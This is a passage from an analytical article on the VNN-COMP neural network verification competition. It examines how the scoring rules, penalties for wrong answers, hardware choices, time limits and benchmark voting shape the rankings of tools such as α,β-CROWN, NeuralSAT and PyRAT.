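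The difficulty of an instance therefore depends partly on how the network is written. This rewriting seems to give logical solvers an opportunity, because the two inner ReLUs are never active together and a solver can record that fact in a single clause.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested five tools on networks with a similar feature. The networks' neurons come in pairs, and either neuron in a pair can be inactive, but never both at once. Troxell and colleagues also ran the tools on two older benchmarks, oval21 (convolutional networks) and MNIST_fc (fully connected networks). Every tool ran on the same kind of server, with 32 processor cores and no GPU.

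| Instances solved | Linked pairs (of 14) | oval21 (of 30) | MNIST_fc (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 15 | 41 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 8 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Marabou | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 | 37 |

The two tools with logical search did poorly on the linked pairs, where they might have had an advantage, but came first and second on oval21, an ordinary robustness benchmark. The ranking depends on the choice of benchmark, but the labels "logical" and "numerical" do not predict how. α,β-CROWN also ran without a GPU, though its developers designed it to use one.

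The 2026 competition included a direct check on how many instances are easy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 46%, on a machine without a GPU. On those instances, the difference between branch and bound and logical search hardly matters. However, 1,007 of its answers were counterexamples, and it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so most proofs required a more powerful method.

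The organisers have also criticised the scoring. A tool gets no points for a benchmark it does not support, so a specialised tool could be the best at its own kind of problem and still finish near the bottom. In 2022 the average tool took part in 7.3 of 13 benchmarks. Brix and colleagues concede that the ranking is "biased towards tools that support all benchmarks". They consider this a useful incentive to build general tools, but worry that it discourages new teams.

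### Fast bounds with either kind of search

An intermediate view is that fast numerical bounds decide the contest and the style of search around them matters less. On this view, logical solvers fell behind because they relied on slow exact calculations, and they could catch up by replacing those calculations.

The best example is NeuralSAT, which combines conflict learning with approximate bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came second of seven tools, running on a GPU machine. Its developers say they did not tune it for individual benchmarks. In 2026 it fell to fourth, though it proved more properties than third-placed PyRAT. Marabou and α,β-CROWN have also each borrowed methods from the other's family.

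Fast bounds do not always require a GPU. PyRAT took third place in 2025 on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. Clause learning may be one reason NeuralSAT did well, so its success does not prove that the style of search is unimportant. A proper test of whether search style matters would keep the bounds the same and change only the search.

### The questions in dispute

Comparing α,β-CROWN with its rivals only on benchmarks they all support would help show whether the scoring creates its lead. If the lead disappears, coverage explains much of the record, and the critics of the contest's design are right on this point. A remaining lead would suggest that the method is better, or at least that its fast bounds are.

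Rerunning the tools on other machines or with longer time limits would show whether the ranking changes. If logical solvers catch up when they have more time, or when every tool runs on CPUs, the contest's conditions helped decide the ranking. If the numerical tools stay ahead on CPUs, their advantage comes from their bounds and search as well as the hardware.

The critics' case is stronger if the leading tools do best on benchmarks proposed by their own developers, while equally good results on outsiders' benchmarks would strengthen the case that the tools use a better method.

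Properties that compare several networks, or cover a whole state space, are the natural way to test whether the kind of query affects which tools win. If logical solvers rank higher on these properties, they have a real strength that the old format didn't measure. If the same tools win, the format limited what the competition measured but didn't change who won.

If new tools built on GPU-batched branch and bound quickly match α,β-CROWN, the method explains much of its success. If they remain far behind, years of development and tuning are a better explanation. A sharp improvement in logical solvers after they adopt fast bounds would support the intermediate view.

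When no tool has refuted a property, the competition treats it as true, though for most of these instances nobody independently knows the answer. Troxell and colleagues tested tools on instances whose answers they knew in advance and found several reporting false counterexamples. They also found a bug, which the developers have since fixed, that made one popular tool report false proofs. The competition's scores may therefore include some false proofs. A checkable proof of the kind Marabou can write out would let others confirm an UNSAT answer without knowing it in advance.

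## How coverage, normalization and penalties shape the score

The published results list every tool's proofs, counterexamples and wrong answers for each benchmark, so anyone can recompute the ranking under different rules and test how much of α,β-CROWN's lead comes from the scoring.

### The formula and its history

A tool first collects raw points on each benchmark:

raw points = 10 × (correct answers) − P × (wrong answers).

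A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing and costs nothing. The organisers then divide by the result of the best tool on that benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × (raw points) / (highest raw points of any tool).

A negative result counts as 0. The tool's total is the sum of its benchmark scores, so every benchmark contributes at most 100, whether it has 12 instances or 1,080.

The penalty P was 100 in 2021 and 2022. The organisers raised it to 150 in 2023, when they also dropped a small bonus for speed. Since 2021, they have divided each tool's score on a benchmark by the best tool's score and weighted all benchmarks equally.

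The 2021 rules also gave a tool only 1 point instead of 10 for an easy counterexample, meaning that random tests or a simple attack could find a counterexample to the same property. In the report by Bak and colleagues, a baseline called randgen found 28 counterexamples on ACAS Xu and got 28 points for them. The best tools found 47 there, so more than half were easy. Müller and colleagues list no separate category for easy counterexamples in 2022, and since then every counterexample has been worth as much as a proof.

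This change helps tools that are weak at proving properties. In 2026 the largest benchmark was safeNLP, which tests sentence classifiers. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, used a standard attack to refute 662 of the 1,080 properties, as many as the best tools did. It proved only 161, compared with 418 for α,β-CROWN, but still scored 76.2. If all these counterexamples had counted as easy under the 2021 rule, it would have scored 46.9 and trailed α,β-CROWN by more.

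### What one instance is worth

Because all benchmarks have equal weight, the weight of a single instance varies widely between them. In 2026, each solved cersyve instance added 8.3 points to a tool's total, with the best tools solving all 12, while each solved safeNLP instance added only 0.09.

One small benchmark accounted for more than half of the margin between first and second place that year. No tool proved any of the 45 properties in the traffic-sign benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Those 14 extra counterexamples contributed 38.9 points to α,β-CROWN's winning margin of 65.4, whereas 14 extra answers on safeNLP would have added 1.3 points.

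Dividing by the best tool's result also means that a benchmark's difficulty hardly affects how many points it offers. α,β-CROWN got 100 for solving 38 of the 60 instances in a benchmark designed to be challenging. It and eight other tools also got 100 for solving all 60 in LinearizeNN. Easy benchmarks therefore mostly reward tools for taking part. LinearizeNN doesn't separate those nine tools, but any tool that skips it misses out on 100 points.

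A tool's score can also depend on what another tool reports. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123, so it scored only 61.5 points there. ACT's proofs count as correct because no tool found a counterexample. Unlike Marabou's proofs on the same benchmark in 2023, they have not been shown to be unsound. Without ACT's entry, α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck would have been slightly larger, at 69.2 points.

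### Coverage and strength

Bak and colleagues observed in 2021 that the tools that entered all or almost all benchmarks did best overall. nnenum came first on ACAS Xu that year but eighth overall, because it competed on only three of the eight scored benchmarks. FastBATLLNN is a more extreme case, since it verifies only two-level lattice networks. In 2023 it scored the maximum of 100 on the one benchmark made of such networks but finished last of seven overall.

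Broad coverage can even make up for wrong answers. In 2022, CGDTest, a testing tool from the University of Waterloo, placed fifth with 408.4 points, ahead of PeregriNN with 399.0 and Marabou with 372.2. CGDTest solved 405 instances, while PeregriNN solved 478 and Marabou solved 450. It also gave 41 wrong answers, while Marabou gave one. But CGDTest took part in 12 benchmarks, compared with seven for PeregriNN and six for Marabou.

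The 2026 results make it possible to separate coverage from strength more carefully. Bright, a new branch and bound tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. It entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and finished seventh with 1,000.5 points, an average of 91 per benchmark entered. α,β-CROWN averaged about 98 over all 24. The table compares the official totals of the top seven tools with three alternatives. The second and fourth columns are calculated from Ladner and colleagues' benchmark tables.

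| | Official total | Total on Bright's 11 benchmarks | Instances solved | Total without any penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,099.4 | 3,164 | 2,361.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,097.4 | 3,108 | 2,268.4 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 995.5 | 2,679 | 1,809.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 948.1 | 2,637 | 1,860.4 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 810.6 | 1,991 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 729.9 | 1,776 | 1,067.8 |
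| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,000.5 |

Bright comes third on the 11 benchmarks it entered. It is 1,343.5 points behind α,β-CROWN in the official ranking, but only 99 of those points come from benchmarks that both tools entered. The other 93% of the gap comes from benchmarks that Bright did not enter. Comparing tools on only those 11 benchmarks favours Bright, since its developers chose the benchmarks their tool could handle.

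All of the top seven tools except CORA solved at least some instances in each of those 11 benchmarks. On these widely supported benchmarks, the leading tools' scores are much closer together than in the official ranking. α,β-CROWN still comes first, but only two points ahead of Vibecheck, and PyRAT reaches 91% of α,β-CROWN's total instead of 77%.

Coverage doesn't explain all of α,β-CROWN's lead. Vibecheck and PyRAT also entered all 24 benchmarks, but they fell behind because they solved fewer instances on the benchmarks that fewer tools supported. For example, PyRAT solved 8 of the 80 instances in a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80.

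NeuralSAT, the closest rival with a logical search, trails α,β-CROWN by 618.5 points. Of these, 200 come from two benchmarks on which it solved nothing, and another 183 come from two on which penalties reduced its score to zero. On the remaining 20 benchmarks it trails by about 235 points, or 12 per benchmark, so α,β-CROWN does have a real advantage, but it is less than half the gap in total scores.

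### A better method or a better library

Coverage depends on software as well as method. To apply bound propagation to a new type of network, a tool needs a rule for bounding each of the network's operations. α,β-CROWN gets these rules from auto_LiRPA, a library its team developed. The library handles convolutions, pooling, recurrent networks, transformers, and functions such as sine and sigmoid. A team that uses the same method without such a library may be unable to enter half of the contest.

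Bright implements much the same GPU bound propagation as α,β-CROWN, but its developers wrote it from scratch and it covers few types of network. SuperSimple, by contrast, has auto_LiRPA's broad coverage but no branch and bound. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much auto_LiRPA contributes by itself.

On Bright's 11 benchmarks, SuperSimple scored 430 points and Bright 1,000. The library let SuperSimple attempt problems that Bright could not, but on the 13 benchmarks that Bright did not enter, SuperSimple scored 235 points, less than a fifth of α,β-CROWN's 1,245. SuperSimple may have lost some points because it had no GPU, but most of the points on these 13 benchmarks seem to require a strong search as well as the library.

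The points that α,β-CROWN gets from coverage are good evidence that the tool is well developed, but much weaker evidence that GPU-batched branch and bound is a better way to search. Tools based on logical search have also achieved broad coverage. Marabou entered nine of the ten scored benchmarks in 2023, and NeuralSAT had results on 22 of 24 in 2026. Broad coverage is arguably an advantage of bound propagation itself, because each operation needs only its own bounding rule and the rules can be combined freely. A solver based on the simplex method needs linear constraints, and a sine or a softmax has no exact linear encoding, even after splitting it into finitely many cases. However, a logical search can use approximate bounds too.

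### What the penalties do

A wrong answer now cancels 15 correct ones, a penalty meant to discourage guessing. An uncertain answer raises a tool's expected score only if the probability that it is correct exceeds 15/16, or about 94%. With the old penalty of 100, the threshold was 10/11, or about 91%.

Some guesses still earn points. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling inputs and searching from the most promising ones. Its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 SobolBox got the full 100 points on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and the two-level lattice networks.

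Since a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, a team that expects its tool to solve nothing on a benchmark can also have it guess without risk. On four of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, no tool found a counterexample. A program that answered UNSAT to every query would have scored 100 on each of those and about 73 on LinearizeNN, where only one property of 60 was false. Its total of at least 473 would have put it ahead of SobolBox, which had 450.8. This weakness affects only the bottom of the ranking, because the leading tools score several times as much.

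The penalties had their largest effect near the top on NeuralSAT. On safeNLP in 2026 it solved 963 of the 1,080 instances, 89% of them, but also received 86 penalties:

963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270.

Its score on the benchmark was therefore 0. The same happened on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose false proofs, where it had 27 correct answers and eight penalties:

27 × 10 − 8 × 150 = 270 − 1,200 = −930.

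If NeuralSAT had kept its correct answers and received no penalties, it would have scored 9,630/10,800 = 89.2% of the maximum on safeNLP and 270/530 = 50.9% on SoundnessBench. According to this calculation from the tables of Ladner and colleagues, its total would have been

1,725.5 + 89.2 + 50.9 = 1,865.6,

enough to pass PyRAT's 1,813.6 and take third place.

Whether NeuralSAT deserved third place depends on what caused its penalties. The organisers penalise false proofs, but they also penalise a tool that reports a counterexample without supplying a valid one, and the table of incorrect results does not separate the two. The difference can matter a lot, as it did for Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, which received 955 penalties and a total of 0 despite 254 correct proofs. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the files in which Agate recorded its counterexamples, so the total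 is almost no guide to the quality of its method.

Penalties also tend to cluster on one benchmark, which suggests that a single fault often produces many of them. All 26 of Marabou's wrong answers in 2021 were on Verivital, a benchmark of networks with pooling layers. In 2023 NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, and Brix and colleagues trace all of them to its misreading constraints on one benchmark. Because a benchmark score can't fall below zero, such faults can't take away points earned on other benchmarks. In the 2026 example, NeuralSAT's score on safeNLP reached zero with the 65th penalty, and the other 21 didn't lower it further.

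### Rankings under other rules

Ranking the 2026 tools by solved instances leaves the first four places of the official ranking unchanged, but moves Bright from seventh to fifth, ahead of NNV and CORA. Instance counts are also biased, because safeNLP supplies almost a third of all regular-track instances. Without safeNLP, NeuralSAT would take third place from PyRAT, with 1,674 solved instances to PyRAT's 1,632.

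NeuralSAT ranked fourth, behind PyRAT, because of the penalty for wrong answers. It would still have been fourth with the earlier penalty of 100 points, and would have passed PyRAT only if the penalty had been below about 23 points, little more than the score for two correct answers. A team that wants to trust a tool's proofs would be unlikely to accept such a small penalty, so PyRAT's third place is reasonable as long as the penalties reflect real errors.

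Small rule changes have altered other rankings too. In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report two rankings. The first accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it, and the second allows an error of one millionth. Under the second rule more counterexamples were valid, and these contradicted 19 of NNV's proofs. NNV's total fell from 796.4 to 697.3 while nnenum's barely changed, from 740.3 to 740.8, so the two tools swapped fifth and sixth place.

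The more lenient rule for counterexamples left the top four of 2025 in the same order but increased the winner's lead from 137 to 240 points. α,β-CROWN's total rose from 1,566.9 to 1,600.0, the maximum possible on 16 benchmarks, so no tool beat it on any of them. NeuralSAT's fell from 1,430.2 to 1,360.1.

α,β-CROWN's first place in 2026 was closer, but it also survives most changes to the formula. The tool solved the most instances, proved the most properties and found the most counterexamples. It also comes first if each benchmark score is simply the percentage of instances solved, with an average of 93% to Vibecheck's 90%. Removing all penalties would increase its lead to 93 points. Nor would leaving out any one benchmark change the winner, although without the traffic signs the lead would shrink to about 26 points.

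α,β-CROWN would have lost to Vibecheck only if the penalty for wrong answers had been much harsher. It received one penalty in the regular track, on SoundnessBench, and Vibecheck received none. Vibecheck would have won if the penalty had been about 500 raw points instead of 150. It would also have won, by 2,278.6 to 2,261.0, if any wrong answer had forfeited the whole benchmark, because α,β-CROWN would have lost its 83 points on SoundnessBench. A forfeit rule would suit users who need every proof to be right, but the result of the competition could then depend on one faulty counterexample file.

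## Hardware options and time limits

The official and recalculated rankings all use results from the same runs. Each tool ran on one machine, chosen by its team, and had to answer within time limits set by the benchmark authors. Other machines or time limits would have changed the answers themselves, and published run times and hardware lists give some idea of how much.

### Machines of equal price

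The organisers rent the machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and each team picks one from a short list. According to Müller and colleagues, every machine on the 2022 list cost about three dollars an hour except one, which was much weaker.

| AWS name | First offered | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5.12xlarge | 2021 | 48 | 384 GB | none |
| p3.2xlarge | 2021 | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
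| m5.16xlarge | 2022 | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 2022 | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| t2.large (the weaker model) | 2022 | 2 | 8 GB | none |

A virtual CPU is a share of a physical processor, usually one of the two threads that a core can run at once. In 2021, a team that wanted a GPU had to accept 8 virtual CPUs instead of 48 and give up most of the memory. Three of the 2022 teams picked the weak machine and finished in the last three places. One of them was FastBATLLNN, which specializes in two-level lattice networks and could compete on only one benchmark anyway.

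Every tool has the same maximum budget for an instance, because the hardware options have equal hourly prices and all tools share a time limit. At three dollars an hour, the 116 seconds allowed for an ACAS Xu query cost just under ten cents. A tool's score doesn't depend on how much of that budget it uses. On one of the harder ACAS Xu queries of 2026, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds, NeuralSAT 43.0 and nnenum 67.0, and each earned ten points.

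The price is also a poor measure of how much useful work a tool can get out of its machine. Software has to run in parallel to make full use of either a GPU or a 48-CPU server. RPM, a Stanford tool that took part in 2021, had no parallel version, so most of the 48 virtual CPUs were of little use to it. A tool that bounds many subproblems at once also has to fit them into the GPU's 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory, and Agate's developer had to reduce the batch size for the larger networks in 2026.

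Numerical precision has an even larger effect on how much a GPU helps. ERAN used 64-bit arithmetic, which its team said was up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some GPUs. It also guarded against rounding errors, which took four times as many operations. Bak and colleagues give the combined slowdown as up to 64 times. ERAN could therefore compute far fewer bounds per GPU hour than a tool that used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

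The rule does not cover software either. In 2022, α,β-CROWN used the commercial optimisers Gurobi and CPLEX on some benchmarks, and VeriNet used another, Xpress. Licence costs did not count against a tool.

The rule may change. Ladner and colleagues complain that running so many tools on AWS is expensive. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers, and they say this will also make it easier to leave AWS. Without a cloud provider's prices, they would need another way to decide which machines are equivalent.

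### From a weak processor to a mixed machine

The GPU machine of 2021 suited tools that did nearly everything on the GPU. ERAN computed bounds on the GPU but solved linear and mixed-integer programs on the CPU. Its team reported that it needed a strong CPU and a strong GPU, or one would delay the other, and that this had happened on the AWS machine. Other teams also told the organisers that their tools would run faster on a machine with both.

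VeriNet's choices suggest that the problem was real. The tool could already use a GPU in 2021, but its team entered it on the 48-CPU machine. In 2022 the g5 machine offered both a GPU and 32 virtual CPUs, and VeriNet's team switched to it. In 2025 and 2026, every team that wanted a GPU chose the g5, although the older V100 machine was still available.

MN-BaB is an exception. It came from the same ETH Zurich group as ERAN and also computed some of its constraints on the CPU, yet in 2022 it ran on the V100 machine, which had only eight virtual CPUs. This may be because MN-BaB used 64-bit numbers on some benchmarks, and the V100 handles these much faster than the A10G.

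With the mixed machine, teams that chose a GPU gave up half of the virtual CPUs from 2022 on, compared with five sixths in 2021. The mixed machine also made the results harder to interpret. A g5 has fairly powerful CPUs as well as a GPU, so a tool's rank can't be credited to the GPU alone.

NNV is among the 2026 GPU entries, but its team says that only one of its methods, a statistical one that gives probabilistic guarantees, uses the GPU. NNV's move to a GPU machine is therefore weaker evidence for GPU-based bounding than PyRAT's.

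### What tools have achieved without a GPU

VeriNet's second place in 2021 is still the best result on a CPU machine since the organisers standardised the hardware. It finished ahead of ERAN and OVAL, which had GPUs. It proved 47 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, and 32 of that difference came from three benchmarks, one with residual networks for small colour photographs and two with networks for handwritten digits. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN solved the same number of instances on ACAS Xu.

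The best CPU entry in 2022 was nnenum, which came fourth. In 2025 PyRAT came third. Kaulen and colleagues list it as running on the m5 machine, which has no GPU, but the PyRAT team's description mentions "fast GPU computation" for larger networks. The description probably covers everything PyRAT can do, including features it could not use on that machine. If the hardware list is wrong, PyRAT's third place doesn't show how well a verifier can do on a CPU.

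PyRAT scored 83% of α,β-CROWN's total in the original 2024 ranking, when it ran on a CPU machine, and 77% in 2026, when it ran on a GPU machine. This comparison is rough. The regular track doubled from 12 to 24 benchmarks in the meantime, so changes other than the hardware may have hidden a benefit from the GPU.

Some of the 2026 benchmarks clearly do not need a GPU. On an m5 machine, nnenum solved all 62 instances of Collins's aircraft maintenance benchmark and all 60 of LinearizeNN. SuperSimple, which also had no GPU and never splits a problem, solved 149 of the 150 instances in a malware classification benchmark, one more than Vibecheck. But many tools did equally well on these easy benchmarks, so the results cannot show how a good CPU tool would do on harder problems.

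Few strong CPU entries remain that could help answer that question. In 2022 five teams used the 64-CPU machine, including the teams behind Marabou, PeregriNN and nnenum, three tools that can prove properties by exhaustive case analysis. In 2026 only three tools ran without a GPU: nnenum, which supports a limited range of networks; SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound; and SuperSimple, which is deliberately basic. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so the recent results don't show how a logical solver performs on a powerful CPU machine.

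The GPU-free comparison by Troxell and colleagues partly fills this gap. Over their three sets of problems, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each solved 69 of 134 instances, Marabou 60 and NeuralSAT 59. α,β-CROWN's bounds and search were still good enough to tie for first, but it solved only nine more instances than Marabou. The totals depend heavily on the choice of problems, but much of α,β-CROWN's usual lead over logical solvers seems to require a GPU.

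### How benchmark authors set the limits

Benchmark authors decide how long a tool may spend on each instance. These limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, for example six instances of one hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. In 2022 the total also had to be at least three hours.

The following limits applied in 2026. Those marked "about" are averages, calculated from the total time and number of instances that Ladner and colleagues give.

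| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | about 600 s | 11.5 h |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | about 900 s | 15.0 h |

Many of these time limits come from dividing six hours by the number of instances. According to the ACAS Xu description, the benchmark's queries originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and the limit was set at 116 seconds to fit all 186 of them under the cap. An engineer certifying a collision-avoidance system is unlikely to stop after two minutes. A few benchmark authors chose limits for reasons other than the cap. The CORA team set a short one, about 30 seconds on average, to encourage fast verification.

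The written rules for 2026 still contain the time cap, but LinearizeNN and ml4acopf exceed it. The extra time had little effect on the ranking. The leading tools tied on LinearizeNN, and α,β-CROWN scored only 2.9 points more than Vibecheck on ml4acopf. Removing both benchmarks would leave the top eight tools in the same order.

### Start-up time and the speed bonus

Before a verifier can start on a problem, it can take about five seconds to import a machine learning library and get access to a GPU, which is longer than many ACAS Xu proofs take. The organisers therefore run each tool on trivial networks, treat its shortest time as its start-up time, and subtract that from its measured runtimes. Müller and colleagues defend this by arguing that a real user would usually start the tool once and then check many properties.

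The correction mostly helps tools that load a lot of software. In 2021 start-up took 0.2 seconds for Marabou, 2.2 for VeriNet and 6.1 for α,β-CROWN. In 2026 it took 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT. Without the correction, PyRAT would lose more than a third of safeNLP's 20-second limit before doing any verification. Someone who checks a single property does have to wait for start-up, but for most uses the organisers' argument seems fair.

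Tests on trivial networks do not measure all of a tool's fixed overhead. On ACAS Xu in 2026, NeuralSAT found most counterexamples in less than 0.2 seconds, but even its fastest proofs took about 11 seconds after the correction. α,β-CROWN finished the easiest proofs in 0.3 seconds. NeuralSAT probably completes an initial phase, such as a search for counterexamples, before it attempts any proof. This does no harm under a limit of 116 seconds, but it could prevent many proofs under a much shorter one.

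In 2021 and 2022, tools also earned bonus points for speed. The fastest tool on an instance got two points on top of the usual ten, and the second fastest got one. Times below one second counted as equal, as did times within 0.2 seconds of each other. The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023, and since then speed within the time limit has not affected the score.

The bonus tended to work against α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner. On ACAS Xu in 2021, nnenum and α,β-CROWN each proved 138 properties and found 47 counterexamples. But nnenum, running on a CPU machine, was fastest or tied for fastest on 155 instances and α,β-CROWN on 67, so nnenum scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 90.7. On another benchmark, OVAL matched α,β-CROWN's answers and scored higher because it was faster.

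VeriNet's times are more informative, because it was α,β-CROWN's closest rival overall. On five of the eight scored benchmarks, VeriNet was fastest or tied for fastest more often than α,β-CROWN. On the residual networks, it was fastest or tied on 29 instances, compared with 12 for α,β-CROWN, yet α,β-CROWN proved 58 properties there and VeriNet 48. VeriNet, running on a CPU, was often quicker on problems that both tools could solve, but α,β-CROWN, running on a GPU, finished more of the hard ones within the time limit. Much shorter limits might therefore have favoured VeriNet.

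### Whether longer limits would change the order

Even without a speed bonus, the score depends on speed, because a tool must finish before the time limit to earn points. With unlimited time, all complete tools would tie on the benchmarks they support, and their scores would differ only because of coverage and wrong answers.

Longer time limits could help α,β-CROWN's rivals more than α,β-CROWN itself, which has less left to gain. In 2026 it solved every instance on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. If longer limits had let Vibecheck also solve every instance on those 13, with no change elsewhere, it would have gained 17.6 points, but it trailed α,β-CROWN by 65.4. Under the same assumption, PyRAT would have gained about 170 points, but it trailed by 530.

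On ACAS Xu, extra time would make no difference to the top tools' results. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 instances, and the longest times listed for Vibecheck and PyRAT were 18 and 25 seconds, far below the limit. NeuralSAT missed three counterexamples, worth 1.6 points. Slower tools might benefit more. Bright, for example, took 107 seconds to complete one proof and left seven instances unsolved.

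Time limits also vary enough across the whole regular track for a rough test of whether α,β-CROWN's rivals mainly lacked time. If they did, their scores should be closer to α,β-CROWN's on benchmarks with long limits. The table compares the top four tools' average scores on the 14 benchmarks with an average limit below five minutes and the ten with an average of about five minutes or more. The averages are calculated from Ladner and colleagues' results.

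| | Limits below five minutes | Limits of about five minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 96.3 | 93.1 |
| PyRAT | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 67.3 | 78.4 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on all ten benchmarks with long limits, while Vibecheck was slightly ahead on the others. That small lead comes from α,β-CROWN's one penalty, on SoundnessBench. PyRAT did equally well in both groups. NeuralSAT seems to improve with longer limits, but penalties had reduced two of its scores in the first group to zero. Without them its average there would be 77.3, almost the same as in the second. The comparison is crude, because authors often give more time to larger networks, which are harder to verify. It offers no sign, though, that α,β-CROWN owes its lead to short limits.

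The benchmark on the stability of neural controllers could be an exception. It allows an average of only about 27 seconds for each of its 80 instances, of which PyRAT solved few and NeuralSAT none. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and in 2025 it had introduced a technique that cut the total running time on this kind of problem by more than half. With more time, NeuralSAT might have solved some instances, but it would have needed at least 71 to overtake PyRAT for third place, even if PyRAT had gained nothing. Nobody has published a run with a longer limit, and NeuralSAT may have failed for reasons unrelated to time.

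The best evidence on long searches comes from the 60 instances of Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark of image classifiers with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. On two of these instances, α,β-CROWN found a proof after 298 and 481 seconds, and no other tool found one. With a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN would have missed both. It left about 5% of the properties of these networks unsolved even with 1,000 seconds each.

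On a few instances of the same benchmark, NeuralSAT, which uses conflict learning, was faster than Vibecheck, one of the two leading GPU-based branch and bound tools. NeuralSAT proved two properties in about 18 seconds each that took Vibecheck more than 90, and a third in 86 seconds that took Vibecheck 363. It also proved two, after 82 and 373 seconds, that Vibecheck could not prove. Vibecheck still solved 13 more instances overall. Longer limits might let NeuralSAT catch up on some of them, but the published times can't show how many, because they don't record how close a run was to finishing when it hit its limit.

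Rerunning the unsolved instances with much longer limits would settle the matter, but it would be expensive. At three dollars an hour, the limits in the regular track already add up to about $400 per tool. *Dynamic algorithm termination for branch-and-bound-based neural network verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) addresses stopping branch-and-bound searches early to save time. SuperSimple's developer cites the paper when discussing the growing computing demands of complete verification.

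Stopping early on an instance cannot raise a tool's score under the present rules, because the tool cannot use the saved time on another instance. Ladner and colleagues mention a batch-processing mode as an idea for future editions. If that meant a single time limit for a whole benchmark, a tool could give up on hopeless instances and work longer on promising ones. The ranking would then also reward tools for judging which searches to continue.

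## Who proposes, filters and votes on the benchmarks

Benchmark authors choose the networks, properties and time limits, and in many cases decide which instances are hard enough to keep. Going by the proposers named in the organisers' reports, groups that also entered a tool supplied seven of the eight scored benchmarks in 2021, eight of the 12 in 2022 and 13 of the 24 in the regular track of 2026. Seven of those 13 came from the α,β-CROWN team.

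### From proposals to votes

In 2021, each team could propose one benchmark, and all participants met online on 1 June to agree on the rules and problems, according to Bak and colleagues. In 2022, the limit rose to two per team, including any outside proposals the team endorsed. In 2023, the organisers ran 14 benchmarks but scored only ten, Brix and colleagues report.

Since 2024, the teams that enter tools have voted on the benchmarks. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the teams for the regular track, but only one vote for the extended track. According to the 2025 VNN-COMP web page, each tool team had one vote, so people who proposed a benchmark without entering a tool could not vote. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks for 2025, and in 2026 there were 24 regular and six extended. Every proposal in both years got at least one vote.

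Teams can vote on benchmarks with a fair idea of how their tools will perform. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gave deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks, 29 May for the vote and 30 June for the finished tools. A team could therefore try its tool on every proposed benchmark before voting, and it had a reason to vote for those on which the tool did well.

The 2026 results show little sign that teams voted only for problems they could solve. Only three tools scored on the traffic-sign benchmark and four on VGGNet16, which uses a very large image classifier, yet at least half of the participants had voted for each. Some voters may have hoped to support these networks by the deadline. The vote also did not move benchmarks that α,β-CROWN handled poorly into the extended track, since the tool got the maximum score on all six benchmarks there.

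Many of the organisers also compete. Six of the nine authors on the 2026 report (Ladner and colleagues) worked on an entry that year, but none belonged to the winning team, α,β-CROWN. If the organisers' own interests affected the rules, there is no obvious reason why that would have favoured the winner.

### Removing what plain CROWN can prove

Brix and colleagues advise authors to avoid benchmarks that every tool can solve, which do not help to rank the tools, and benchmarks that no tool can solve at all. The α,β-CROWN team adjusted the difficulty by testing candidate images with two simple methods. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image step by step in the direction that most weakens the correct answer. The other was plain CROWN, the basic form of linear bound propagation, which does not optimise the slopes α or split the problem.

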